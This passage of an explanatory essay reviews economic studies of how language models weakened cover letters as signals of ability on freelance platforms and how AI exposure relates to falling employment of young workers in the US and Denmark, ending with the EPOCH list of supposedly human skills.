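Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect on letters by comparing workers with and without access, before and after the launch. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had tailored their letters least improved the most, as in the worked example. Access also seemed to increase callbacks, meaning private chats that an employer opens with an applicant, by about 5%, but Cui and colleagues do not consider this result robust. The comparison also assumes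 that the effect of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, had stabilized by the time the tool launched.

After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% across the whole market, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Because this result comes from comparing the market before and after the launch, GPT-4 and employers' growing awareness of AI may have contributed along with the tool. The drop came in the first month and was larger among employers who had hired on the platform before.

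The tool also affected people who did not use it. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for other letters. Some of those other letters may have come from ChatGPT. But a freelancer who still wrote every letter by hand would have lost some of the reward for doing so, because employers could not reliably tell those letters from AI-written ones.

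Employers relied more on a signal that was harder to fake, the reputation score that the platform calculates from a worker's past jobs and reviews. The link between this score and callbacks became 22% stronger, while its link to job offers hardly changed, so reputation seems to have mattered more for deciding whom to talk to than for the final choice. Cui and colleagues found no change in bids, pay or the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project.

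### Why the totals held steady

Hiring and pay in a market can stay the same even while able workers lose as much as they do in the simulation, because the simulation's most striking result is about who gets hired. If a client hires the third best of five programmers instead of the best, the client has still filled one job, perhaps for the same fee. Even in the simulation, the share of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%.

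Galdin and Silbert also removed the signal entirely, whereas in 2023 its link with callbacks had weakened by only about half. A partial loss should have smaller effects, which might take longer than five months to appear.

The findings on pay are harder to reconcile, because the simulation predicts a 5% fall and Cui and colleagues found none. Galdin and Silbert's raw figures don't settle the matter. The average winning bid fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 afterwards, close to the simulated fall. But the share of awarded jobs won by the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%, which is odd if employers had begun to choose by price. Jobs were attracting twice as many applicants by then, though, so the lowest bidder had more competition.

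All this evidence is old for such a fast-moving technology. The $26 estimate and the simulation use data that end in November 2022, and the latest applications in either study date from July 2024. Models can now do much of a freelance coding job in addition to writing the application, so a sample of finished code may raise the same doubts as a cover letter.

### When a model makes ability easier to see

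In the Freelancer.com data, nobody could check employers' guesses against independent facts about the applicants. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments from 2023 that allowed this check, because the researchers knew the work histories of the 343 participants. Some participants wrote pitches for jobs in data science or management consulting, and others pitched business ideas in retail or education. Each wrote for a field they had worked in and for one they had not, first unaided and then with ChatGPT available. Then 801 evaluators with hiring or investing experience each read eight pitches, knowing which ones involved ChatGPT, and estimated how likely it was that the writer had real experience in the field.

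ChatGPT made the pitches slightly better and much more alike. On average, evaluators put the chance that a writer had real experience at 45% whether or not the writer had ChatGPT, when the true figure was about half. But ChatGPT made them worse at telling which writers had experience. Their errors grew by 4–9%, depending on the measure, though the rise in average squared error, the simplest measure, was too small to distinguish from chance.

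Even at their best, the pitches were a weak guide to experience. Across the whole experiment, evaluators thought the writer was more than 60% likely to have real experience for 36% of the pitches by experienced writers and 32% of those by inexperienced ones. The employer in the worked example could sort applicants perfectly before the model was available, but the evaluators in the experiment never came close, so they had less accuracy to lose.

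Cowgill and colleagues also show that a model can improve an employer's judgment. They treat the strength of a pitch as a sum:

s = a + e + g + ε

Here a is the writer's effort, e is expertise, g is the boost the writer gets from the model, and ε is chance. The evaluator sees only s and wants to know e. A boost unrelated to expertise adds noise. But if experts get a much bigger boost than everyone else, the gap between the two groups widens and the evaluator can tell them apart more easily.

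In their example, expertise and chance vary equally, and the boost has twice the variance of either. Without a model, the pitch accounts for half the variation in expertise. With a model, the share falls to a quarter if the boost is unrelated to expertise. It exceeds half only if the correlation between boost and expertise is above about 0.44.

In the experiments, inexperienced writers gained slightly more from ChatGPT overall. Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, however, experienced people gained more, and on one of two measures evaluators judged writers from these countries more accurately when they used ChatGPT. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that people who have worked in a field know its English vocabulary and can steer the model, even if their general English is poor. For these applicants, a cover letter used to be partly a test of English. Many of the freelancers in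 the Freelancer.com studies live in India and Pakistan, so ChatGPT may have helped some able programmers whose written English had held them back.

*Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which models improved covering letters, again helping weaker applicants most. The better letters brought no more interview invitations, because most of the improvement was in standard passages that matter less to recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using models, they placed more value on good letters that people had written themselves. Applicants who write their own letters would benefit from that only if their authorship could be verified.

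### Track records and newcomers

A long record of satisfied clients is stronger evidence of ability than a letter. A model can't produce such a record in five minutes, and a poor worker would struggle to build one, but an able beginner doesn't have one either.

Suppose two programmers apply for a $100 job. One is average and has forty decent reviews, and the other is excellent and has none. Before ChatGPT, the newcomer could stand out by spending an extra minute on the proposal, and a clearly better proposal was worth as much as a $26 discount. Now the client skims the proposals and starts with the reviews. The newcomer doesn't get a chat with the client, so they get no job and no review, and they apply for the next job with the same disadvantage. The platform makes this worse by listing applicants by reputation score unless the client changes the order.

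Before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's sample had never won a job on the platform when they applied, though these workers sent only about one in eight applications. Among hired workers, those with higher reputation scores were more likely to earn five stars, and this was still true in 2024. But everything employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in Galdin and Silbert's estimates of ability. A client who relies on reviews will probably hire someone dependable but will miss many able newcomers. Cui and colleagues suggest that the shift towards reputation may favour established workers, but they did not measure how newcomers fared.

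They also warn that the loss could be worse elsewhere. Freelancer.com shows every client a detailed work history, so employers could still judge applicants by that when letters lost their value. Employers recruiting first-time job seekers often have little else to go on. An agency considering the junior copywriter has reason to doubt the letter and the samples, and may give more weight to the name of the university or a recommendation from a friend of the owner. Those signals are hard to fake, but they favour people with the right background, and they matter more if agencies are also hiring fewer juniors.

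Cowgill and colleagues also worry that evaluators might turn to demographic characteristics. They cite research on American laws that kept criminal records out of early hiring decisions. After these laws took effect, some employers appeared to judge applicants by their demographic group instead.

### What could serve as proof instead

Any replacement for the letter has to meet Spence's condition even when everyone has a model. Employers seem willing to pay for something like this. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, evaluators offered 6–9% more for an outside check, such as a background investigation, when the writer had ChatGPT. When asked what kinds of evidence they preferred, recruiters most often chose interviews.

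Work samples are the most obvious proof of ability because they show the work itself. But a sample produced at home has the same weakness as the letter. The copywriter could have produced the folder of garden-chair descriptions in ten minutes with a model. The agency can still learn something about the applicant's ability by asking them to explain why they cut a sentence, or to rewrite a description on the spot for a different client. Someone who pasted in the text will struggle to do either.

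People can also add something visible to a model's draft. More than three-quarters of the letters drafted with Freelancer.com's tool went out within a minute, but workers who had written better letters before it was introduced spent longer editing. When the same worker spent 3.2 minutes longer than usual on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44%. Cui and colleagues caution that the extra editing may not have caused the difference, since people may spend longer on applications for jobs that suit them.

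Supervised tests restore the difference in how long the task takes applicants. If the agency has them write in its office without a model, the letter again takes some of them one hour and others four. The agency then has to decide whether it wants to measure unaided writing, since a copywriter who will use a model every day may never need to do it. But if the agency allows the model and the model does most of the task, the scores may be too close together to distinguish good applicants well. Cowgill and colleagues assume that employers want real expertise, but note that employers may come to look for other qualities as models take over parts of that expertise.

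Supervision also shifts the burden from the applicant to the employer. A client with 60 applicants for a $110 job will draw up a shortlist rather than supervise 60 tests. If the shortlist is based on reviews, it will exclude newcomers before they can take the test.

### Testing leadership with AI teammates

Leadership and other human skills are harder still to test, because people use them with other people. Assembling a team for each applicant is slow and expensive. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) asked in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* whether AI teammates could replace human ones in these tests.

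In the study, 249 people led teams of three followers through puzzles that nobody could solve alone. In one puzzle, the team had to identify a strange fish and the virus making it ill. Each member received eight clues, half of them private, and some of the clues were irrelevant. The followers could talk only to the leader, by text. The leader had to draw out the useful clues before time ran out, then divide 100 points among five possible answers according to how likely each seemed. Every leader led six human teams and six teams of AI agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. About half started with the human teams and half with the AI teams, so that practice would not favour either.

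A good result with one team may only mean the team was good. Weidmann and colleagues therefore repeatedly assigned the human followers at random and looked for leaders whose teams kept doing well. Leaders made a large difference. On average across the two kinds of team, a leader one standard deviation above the mean solved 53% of the problems, and a leader one standard deviation below it solved 10%.

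Leaders' scores with AI teammates correlated at 0.81 with their scores in human teams after correcting for measurement error, and at 0.67 before the correction, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.67 means that about 73 of every 100 people in the top half with AI teammates would also be in the top half with human ones, compared with 50 by chance. Controlling for the leaders' own puzzle-solving, typing speed and general reasoning lowered the corrected correlation to 0.69, so the test seems to measure more than speed and skill at puzzles.

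Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but the number of words they wrote made no difference. Scores did not vary with age, gender, ethnicity or education. That makes the test promising for newcomers, since someone with no degree or reviews could do well on it. It cost $23 per person with AI teammates and $114 with human ones.

The test measures a narrow kind of leadership, though, because nobody had to calm an angry client or tell a colleague that their work was poor. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human teams but not with AI agents, so the test probably misses some of the warmth that advocates of human skills value. Weidmann and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and say the crucial next step is to compare scores with success in real workplaces. Employers who used the test for hiring would also need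 to supervise it, because a candidate at home could ask another model what to say next.

At $23 per candidate, the test may suit some employers better than others. Evaluators in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments said they would pay about $39 on average for an outside check on one candidate, so an agency filling a permanent post might well test each person it shortlists. A Freelancer.com client who tested all 60 applicants would spend $1,380, more than ten times the price of the job. The test would make more sense for freelance work if a freelancer could take it once and show the result to every client, as people do with a degree. But clients would have to learn to trust the result, and beginners would have to pay for the test before they had won any work.

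## Who has lost work so far

Premise 1 of the human-skills argument is that language models now do work by which people used to show their value. Recruiters and freelancers already notice this in individual dealings. If the change is large, employment records should also show fewer people working in the jobs that models can do. In the United States, where most of the research comes from, total employment in those jobs has kept growing, but employment of people in their early twenties in them has not. Economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI.

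### Six findings from American payrolls

Much of the debate began with *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which tracks monthly employment using data from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million workers. The three Stanford economists first released the study in August 2025, and their August 2026 revision includes data through June 2026. Their main sample is limited to full-time employees under 70 at firms with records for every month since January 2021, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

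Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank occupations by exposure, mainly using ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. For these, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A task counts in full if the model could do this alone, and by half if it would need extra software. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divide the occupations into fifths. Freight handlers, cleaners and forklift drivers are among the largest occupations in the least exposed fifth, and the most exposed fifth includes software developers. The researchers also use Anthropic's figures on automation and complementary use by occupation.

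They report six findings:

1. AI has not displaced workers across the economy. Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
2. Employment of workers aged 22–25 in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of the same age group in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.
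3. The gap has widened steadily since the first version of the study.
4. Firms are hiring fewer young people in exposed occupations, and young people are not leaving those jobs at a higher rate.
5. The falls are mostly in occupations where people use AI for automation. Where use is mainly complementary, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.
6. Firms have changed how many people they employ more than what they pay them in base salary.

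The 19% measures how far employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell behind their employment in the others, not the share of jobs lost. For every 1,000 people of that age who worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022, there were about 890 by June 2026, a fall of 11%. Employment of the same age group in the other three fifths rose by about 10%. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would have numbered 1,100, and 890 is 19% below that. Nearly half of the shortfall is growth in the other occupations. Employment of 22–25-year-olds as a whole fell by only about 2%, because the less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss.

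The study also does not follow the same 1,000 people. Someone who was 24 in November 2022 had left the age group by 2026, so the group shrinks whenever firms recruit too few replacements, even if they dismiss nobody. Young workers left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. So most of the lost work in these figures comes from firms not hiring people, rather than dismissing them. Shopify's rule on new posts would cause losses of this kind.

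The automation finding is the strongest hint that AI is involved. Occupations with one standard deviation more automation use had about 10% lower employment growth among workers aged 22–25 and about 4% lower among those aged 26–30. For people in their thirties and older, the link was small and mostly indistinguishable from chance. More complementary use went with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced the early usage figures with ones from September 2025 to April 2026, the automation pattern held, but the results for complementary use became mixed.

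Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% in August 2025 and 16% later that autumn, and other researchers still quote them. Those figures came from a regression that compared groups of workers within the same firm, to remove the effect of anything that affected the whole firm. The new figure of 19% is a simple comparison of growth rates, so the rise from 13% to 19% doesn't measure how much the gap has grown. By the simple comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025 and grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

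Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since improved how they match job titles to occupations and fill in missing ones. When they reran the 2025 regression on the corrected data, with the same rules for including firms, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 to 5.3 log points (at this size, a log point is close to 1%), small enough that it could easily be chance. The estimated decline for the next most exposed fifth grew from 10.5 to 12.8 log points and remained statistically significant. If exposure is the cause, it is odd that the second most exposed group shows the clearer decline.

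### Education, earlier trends and the limits of the sample

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides exposure, and any of these differences might have hurt young workers after 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to remove some of them by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table gives the gap in employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026 for workers aged 22–25 at firms with records since 2018.

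| Difference between occupations that they removed | Remaining gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (could be chance) |

Controlling for education halves the gap, and which estimate is better depends on why exposed jobs employ so many graduates. If jobs that require degrees mostly involve work people learn from textbooks, which models do well, then controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect, and the larger estimate is better. If demand for graduates fell for other reasons, or the pandemic left recent graduates less prepared, the smaller estimate is better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two as the ends of a range. They also find that in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment fell in the most exposed jobs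 and grew in the least exposed, so problems specific to graduates cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. The relative employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points in the first months of the pandemic, then began to fall after mid-2020. Morgan Frank and colleagues, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, also found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT. By November 2022, however, young workers' relative employment in these occupations was back at its 2018–2019 level. If the pandemic boom had merely been unwinding, the fall should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points. The end of the boom therefore doesn't explain the whole decline, though a slower change that was already reducing entry-level hiring might have contributed.

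Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen conceded more about the timing in a February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. With the within-firm method, the decline became notable only in 2024, and they concluded that the earlier fall was probably due at least partly to other causes. A start in 2024 fits AI as the cause better than one in late 2022, since few firms could have reorganised their recruitment within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

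The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms, manufacturing and exposed occupations, and it leaves out firms that closed. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap between the most and least exposed fifths of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, and the true gap could be zero. The payroll gap over the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payrolls. They disagree most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs gaining. Part of the disagreement may come from changes the Census Bureau made to the survey's weights in 2024. The payroll study is therefore good evidence about young people in white-collar industries but not about the size of the gap in the country as a whole.

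Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they call the results "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates", and say that no single study, including theirs, is definitive.

### The same gap in earlier recessions

Public government records of employment by industry and state go back to the 1990s, so they allow a comparison with earlier recessions that ADP's records cannot provide. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the government records to compare workers aged 22–24 with workers aged 35–44, and the most exposed fifth of industries with the rest. The November 2026 version applies the same list of exposed industries to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009,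 in the 21 states with data for all three periods.

The table gives their results in log points. The last row is the gap between young workers in exposed and other industries, minus the same gap for older workers. This subtraction removes any effect that was the same for workers of all ages in an industry.

| Change in employment | 2001 and aftermath | 2008–2009 and aftermath | 2022 to end of 2025 |
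|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | –10.8 | –25.9 | –14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | –9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | –6.8 | –7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | –6.5 | –10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative gap for the young | –16.8 | –19.3 | –17.8 |

For the recent period, the gap is –14.3 – 8.2 = –22.5 for young workers and 2.3 – 6.9 = –4.6 for older workers. The difference is about –17.8 after rounding, or roughly 16% as an ordinary percentage, which is close to the payroll result. But the gaps were about as large after 2001 and 2008, before employers had language models. Something else made employers cut back on young recruits in these same industries then, and it could have happened again.

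The recent period differs from the earlier ones in two ways. In 2001 and 2008, older workers in exposed industries also lost ground, while this time their employment rose slightly, although the rise is small enough to be chance. The earlier gaps also came with recessions, while total employment has been growing in the recent period. Meng and Chen measured the gap in 30 overlapping three-year periods between 2004 and 2019, excluding the 2007–2009 recession, and almost all the values lay between –8 and +8, so a gap of –17.8 is unusual outside a recession. They conclude that a similar pattern can accompany other shocks, and that its recurrence does not rule out a contribution from AI.

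Another of their tests leaves open whether exposure explains the gap. They reassigned the "exposed" label to industries at random 999 times. When any industry could receive the label, almost none of the random assignments produced a gap as large as the real one. When the label could move only between industries in the same broad sector, such as finance, about 12% did. Exposed industries cluster in a few sectors, so the gap may reflect young people struggling to enter those sectors, whatever the reason.

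Meng and Chen also used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, which records occupations. Between July 2025 and September 2026, the relative gap for workers aged 22–25 was –12.7 log points. When they gave equal weight to every combination of occupation, state and month instead of adding up all the workers first, the gap shrank to –2.0, which could easily be chance. The same change barely affected the industry results. The survey's support for the payroll study therefore depends on how the data are weighted, and may come from a few large occupations.

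Meng and Chen's work also complicates the finding that the gap comes from fewer hires rather than more departures. A person who starts a job and leaves it within the same quarter can be counted as both a hire and a departure, or left out of both counts. The choice doesn't change the net loss of young workers, but reduced hiring accounts for about a fifth of that loss if Meng and Chen count such people and about three-fifths if they leave them out. This matters to graduates looking for work, who may face firms that have stopped recruiting or firms that still recruit but don't keep people.

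### Interest rates and remote work

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and firms that pay more to borrow tend to recruit less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. Occupations exposed to AI were less sensitive than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates and has little exposure. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

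These replies make interest rates an unlikely main cause but don't rule them out, because the estimates come from rate changes before 2020, mostly capture effects on goods-producing industries, and do not separate young workers from old. Meng and Chen ran their own check but found their measure of interest-rate sensitivity too weak to settle the matter.

Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that many studies have mistaken the effects of remote work for those of AI, because the two reached the same occupations at nearly the same time. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top for exposure to both, and electricians and cleaners rank near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77.

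They argue that firms let new recruits take up experienced colleagues' time because the recruits will become experienced too. When people work from home, supervision takes more effort and beginners learn more slowly, so firms shift their hiring towards people who already know the job. One study they cite found that software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3% more feedback on their work.

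Lambert and Schindler compared AI and remote work as explanations for the fall in junior hiring, using 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. When they looked at each factor alone, occupations two standard deviations more exposed to either one saw the junior share of new hires fall by about 5 percentage points by 2025. When they put both into the same regression, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero. Firms that had actually offered remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–2022 also went on to hire a smaller share of juniors. Lambert and Schindler could not run the same test for firms that adopted AI, because no adoption data exist at that scale.

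Brynjolfsson and colleagues then ran the same regression on their payroll data and got the opposite result. With both factors included, the AI effect grew from 1.06 to 1.52 percentage points of the junior share for each standard deviation of exposure in 2025, and the harmful effect of remote work disappeared. They attribute the difference to the data. Lambert and Schindler take their hiring records mostly from LinkedIn profiles and classify a hire as junior based on the post and the person's work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age. A firm that stopped advertising for "junior analysts" but still hired 24-year-olds as analysts would show a decline in Lambert and Schindler's data but not in the payroll data.

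Jobs with high exposure to AI can often be done from home, so a regression can separate the two factors only through occupations where they differ. Bank tellers, receptionists and office clerks, for example, are highly exposed to AI but cannot easily work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that among jobs that are hard to do from home, young workers also did worse in the more exposed ones. Remote work cannot easily explain that result, though it may still explain part of the decline among software developers or consultants.

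The two causes may also have worked together. In the Forked Lightning newsletter article *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming suggests that remote work split junior office jobs into separate written tasks that a machine could take over. Deming dates the relative fall in junior hiring to early 2022, before ChatGPT. Lambert and Schindler, whose chart he reproduces, date the sharp downward break to late 2022, so even the starting point is a matter of judgement. They add that their evidence covers only the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025, and does not rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market.

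### Denmark, and what a null result can show

Most of these studies infer AI's effect from what models could do in a job. A more direct method is to ask which workplaces use AI and compare them with those that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does this in Denmark, where survey answers can be linked to official records of each worker's employer, hours and earnings. The survey, conducted in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including journalists, marketing professionals, software developers and office clerks. The employment records run to December 2024.

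Early-career employment in exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark as it has in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline. Their employment, hiring and departures changed no differently from those of other workplaces, for early-career staff and everyone else, even where employers also supplied their own chatbot and training. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects larger than 2% on the earnings and recorded hours of workers who used chatbots. They could detect other changes, such as chatbot users moving into new occupations more often than non-users.

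This is strong evidence against the explanation that, up to the end of 2024, workplaces were adopting chatbots and then cutting their junior staff. Other explanations remain possible. A firm might stop recruiting juniors because its managers expect AI to do the work soon, whether or not its staff use a chatbot today. Adopters and non-adopters would then cut back alike, so comparing them would not reveal the effect. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero. On the wider worry about effects on non-adopters, they reply that the eleven occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and that an economic model gives little reason to expect large effects on non-adopters if adopters themselves did not change. This is reassuring about workers in general but does not explain the Danish decline among the young.

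The comparison is also between workplaces with more chatbot use and workplaces with less. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work. Where employers combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training, 93% had, but only 28% used one every day. The comparison therefore misses any effect that chatbots had on both kinds of workplace.

The main limit of the Danish records is that they stop in December 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' within-firm estimates for the United States show the decline emerging only that year. Since then companies have begun to use AI agents. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares American companies by how closely their share prices moved with the amount of work that customers gave to AI agents each week. Companies one standard deviation more exposed by this measure had 2.1% lower growth in job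 advertisements over the next six months, and 4.7% lower growth in the six months after Anthropic released a much more capable version of its coding agent. Total use of AI, including ordinary chatbots, showed no separate effect. The study counts advertisements rather than jobs, does not separate juniors from other staff, and relies on share prices, which reflect investors' guesses about a company. Still, if agents affect employment and chatbots hardly do, Danish data on chatbots could not have shown much.

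American evidence on adoption conflicts with Denmark's. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes a study of firms that advertised for staff to integrate generative AI. Within six quarters of early 2023, junior employment at those firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms as they slowed hiring, while senior employment showed no break in trend. Hiring an AI integrator signals a deeper commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot, which may explain the difference from Denmark. These firms are also unusual and may have planned to employ fewer juniors anyway. Meng and Chen cite a different study in which firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

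Null results from national data need the same care. In the household survey that Meng and Chen used, the relative gap for young workers was only –1.8 log points between November 2022 and June 2025. But the survey includes so few young people in each occupation that, by Meng and Chen's calculation, it would reliably detect only a gap of about 11 log points or more. A real decline of 5% or 8% would probably have gone unnoticed, so the small gap doesn't show that AI had no effect in those years.

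Totals for all ages can also hide job losses. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) found no relation up to early 2026 between an industry's exposure to AI and the rate at which its businesses created or cut jobs. They point out that this could mean AI has no effect on payrolls, but that their model predicts the same result if AI has an effect and spreads slowly. In the model, a sudden improvement in AI cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once, while the same improvement spread over seven years causes a dip of only a quarter of a percent. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a 19% shortfall among all of them would reduce total employment by less than 2%.

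Other studies are also divided. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists some that find declining employment or hiring of young people in exposed occupations in the United States and Sweden, and others that find no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. The evidence supports a modest version of premise 1. Young people are finding it harder to enter occupations that models can partly do, and AI is probably one of the causes, but nobody has established how much it contributes. There is little sign so far that employers have dismissed experienced workers in large numbers, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

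### Why experienced workers held up

In the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment of workers aged 35–49 grew by about 10%, while employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by 11%. Supporters of the human-skills argument see this difference as the important result. Experienced workers have more tacit knowledge, which is hard to get from text. If that knowledge protected them, the difference gives some support to the advice to develop abilities that models lack.

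Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for evidence of this by having a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, read descriptions of 7,514 job titles and rate from 1 to 10 how much each job relies on codified knowledge and, separately, on tacit knowledge. The instructions defined tacit knowledge to include coaching, negotiation, persuasion and sensitivity to other people's reactions, so the tacit knowledge rating is the closest measure of human skills in the employment studies.

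Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among older workers grew faster in jobs with a high tacit rating, even after controlling for education. Among workers aged 22–25, employment grew more slowly in jobs with a high codified rating, but that pattern was no longer statistically significant after controlling for education. They did not report a matching gain for young people in tacit jobs. These results give little support to the hope that a 23-year-old can be safe by choosing an occupation that depends on persuasion and coaching. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the whole analysis suggestive and non-causal.

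The rating also describes jobs rather than the people in them, so it cannot show whether the better negotiator of two account managers in the same firm was more likely to keep a job or get one. The occupations that young people moved towards do not obviously depend heavily on human skills. The least exposed fifth includes home health aides and hairdressers, but its largest occupations involve moving freight, cleaning rooms and driving forklifts. Young people's employment fell in exposed occupations including customer service, where patience and tact matter every day.

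Experience also protects workers in ways unrelated to skill. In the United States, both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022 for workers of all ages, which some economists call a "low hire, low fire" market. When firms hire and dismiss few people, most people with jobs keep them and people looking for a first job struggle, however good either group may be at working with others. Older workers may be safe because dismissing them is costly, because they know one firm's systems and clients, or because they were hired before 2022. Meng and Chen's table shows that young people in the same industries also fell behind older ones in the 2001 and 2008 recessions, when tacit knowledge could not have been protecting anyone from a language model.

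These studies also do not show that experienced workers gained from proving their human skills. Base pay in the ADP data, which excludes bonuses and shares, changed little with AI exposure, and other evidence is needed to tell whether employers pay more for such skills. If people acquire tacit knowledge in entry-level jobs, the same figures also suggest that newcomers may find it harder to become the kind of experienced worker whose employment held up.

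Testing the argument directly would require measuring people's skills before they apply for work, then recording who gets hired and who keeps the job. Payroll records contain job titles, ages and salaries. Household surveys add education, and LinkedIn profiles add self-reported information. The test of leadership with AI teammates could supply the skill measure, but nobody has yet linked its scores to employment records.

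## Which skills are said to stay human

Employment records show that experienced workers mostly kept their jobs, but not whether human skills protected them. Testing premise 3 of the human-skills argument, that some skills will stay rare in machines, requires evidence about the skills themselves.

A task can stay with people because models cannot do it, because people do it at a lower relative cost even if machines do it better, or because buyers want a person to do it or the law requires one. An advertising agency might keep a copywriter for client meetings because no model can calm an angry client, because the agency gets more out of its AI budget by spending it on drafts, or because the client refuses to deal with a machine. The first reason could disappear if a better model learned to calm clients. Relative cost could keep the copywriter employed however good models become, but perhaps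 at a tiny wage. The client's refusal protects the job only as long as the client will pay for a person.

The economist Daniel Susskind has asked what paid work would remain if machines did every economically useful task more productively than people. He describes three limits to automation. General equilibrium limits come from relative cost, preference limits from people preferring work done by a person, and moral limits from the belief that a person ought to do it. Susskind does not rely on a list of tasks machines cannot do, because he thinks such lists have a poor record. Economists once thought medical diagnosis was safe from automation because doctors could not spell out the judgment behind it. Programmers then built systems that diagnosed by finding patterns in thousands of earlier cases, without copying the doctor's judgment.

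### The EPOCH list

The most developed recent list of human abilities is EPOCH, by Isabella Loaiza and Roberto Rigobon of the MIT Sloan School of Management. The letters stand for empathy, presence, opinion, creativity and hope. Rigobon's lecture slides, *The EPOCH of AI* (2026), name the capabilities in each group. The job examples below come from MIT Sloan's *These human capabilities complement AI's shortcomings* and from a blog post, *How Humans and AI Can Complement Each Other in the Workplace* (2025).

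| Group | Some of its capabilities | Work that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | emotional intelligence, cooperation, communication | social work, teaching |
| Presence | trust, physical presence, non-verbal cues | nursing, hairdressing, journalism |
| Opinion | ethics, critical thinking, intuition | law, medicine, management |
| Creativity | curiosity, imagination, originality | design, science |
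| Hope | vision, grit, leadership | starting a company |

*The Limits of AI in Financial Services* (Loaiza and Rigobon, 2025) describes AI models as universal approximators, systems that imitate a complicated process by combining many simple functions. Loaiza and Rigobon argue that such systems inherently struggle in five situations: when data are scarce, when the model must go far beyond its training data, when several answers are acceptable, when the goal is a relationship rather than an answer, and when people act on beliefs that the data do not support. They then interviewed experts about the abilities people use in those situations and sorted the answers into the five groups.

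The list of skills that AI will "never be able to substitute" is a set of predictions from a theory about how models learn. It is not based on tests of models' empathy or creativity. The theory is weaker than it sounds, because knowing that a system approximates functions does not tell us how well a particular model will handle a rare case. That depends on what the model has learned from other cases.

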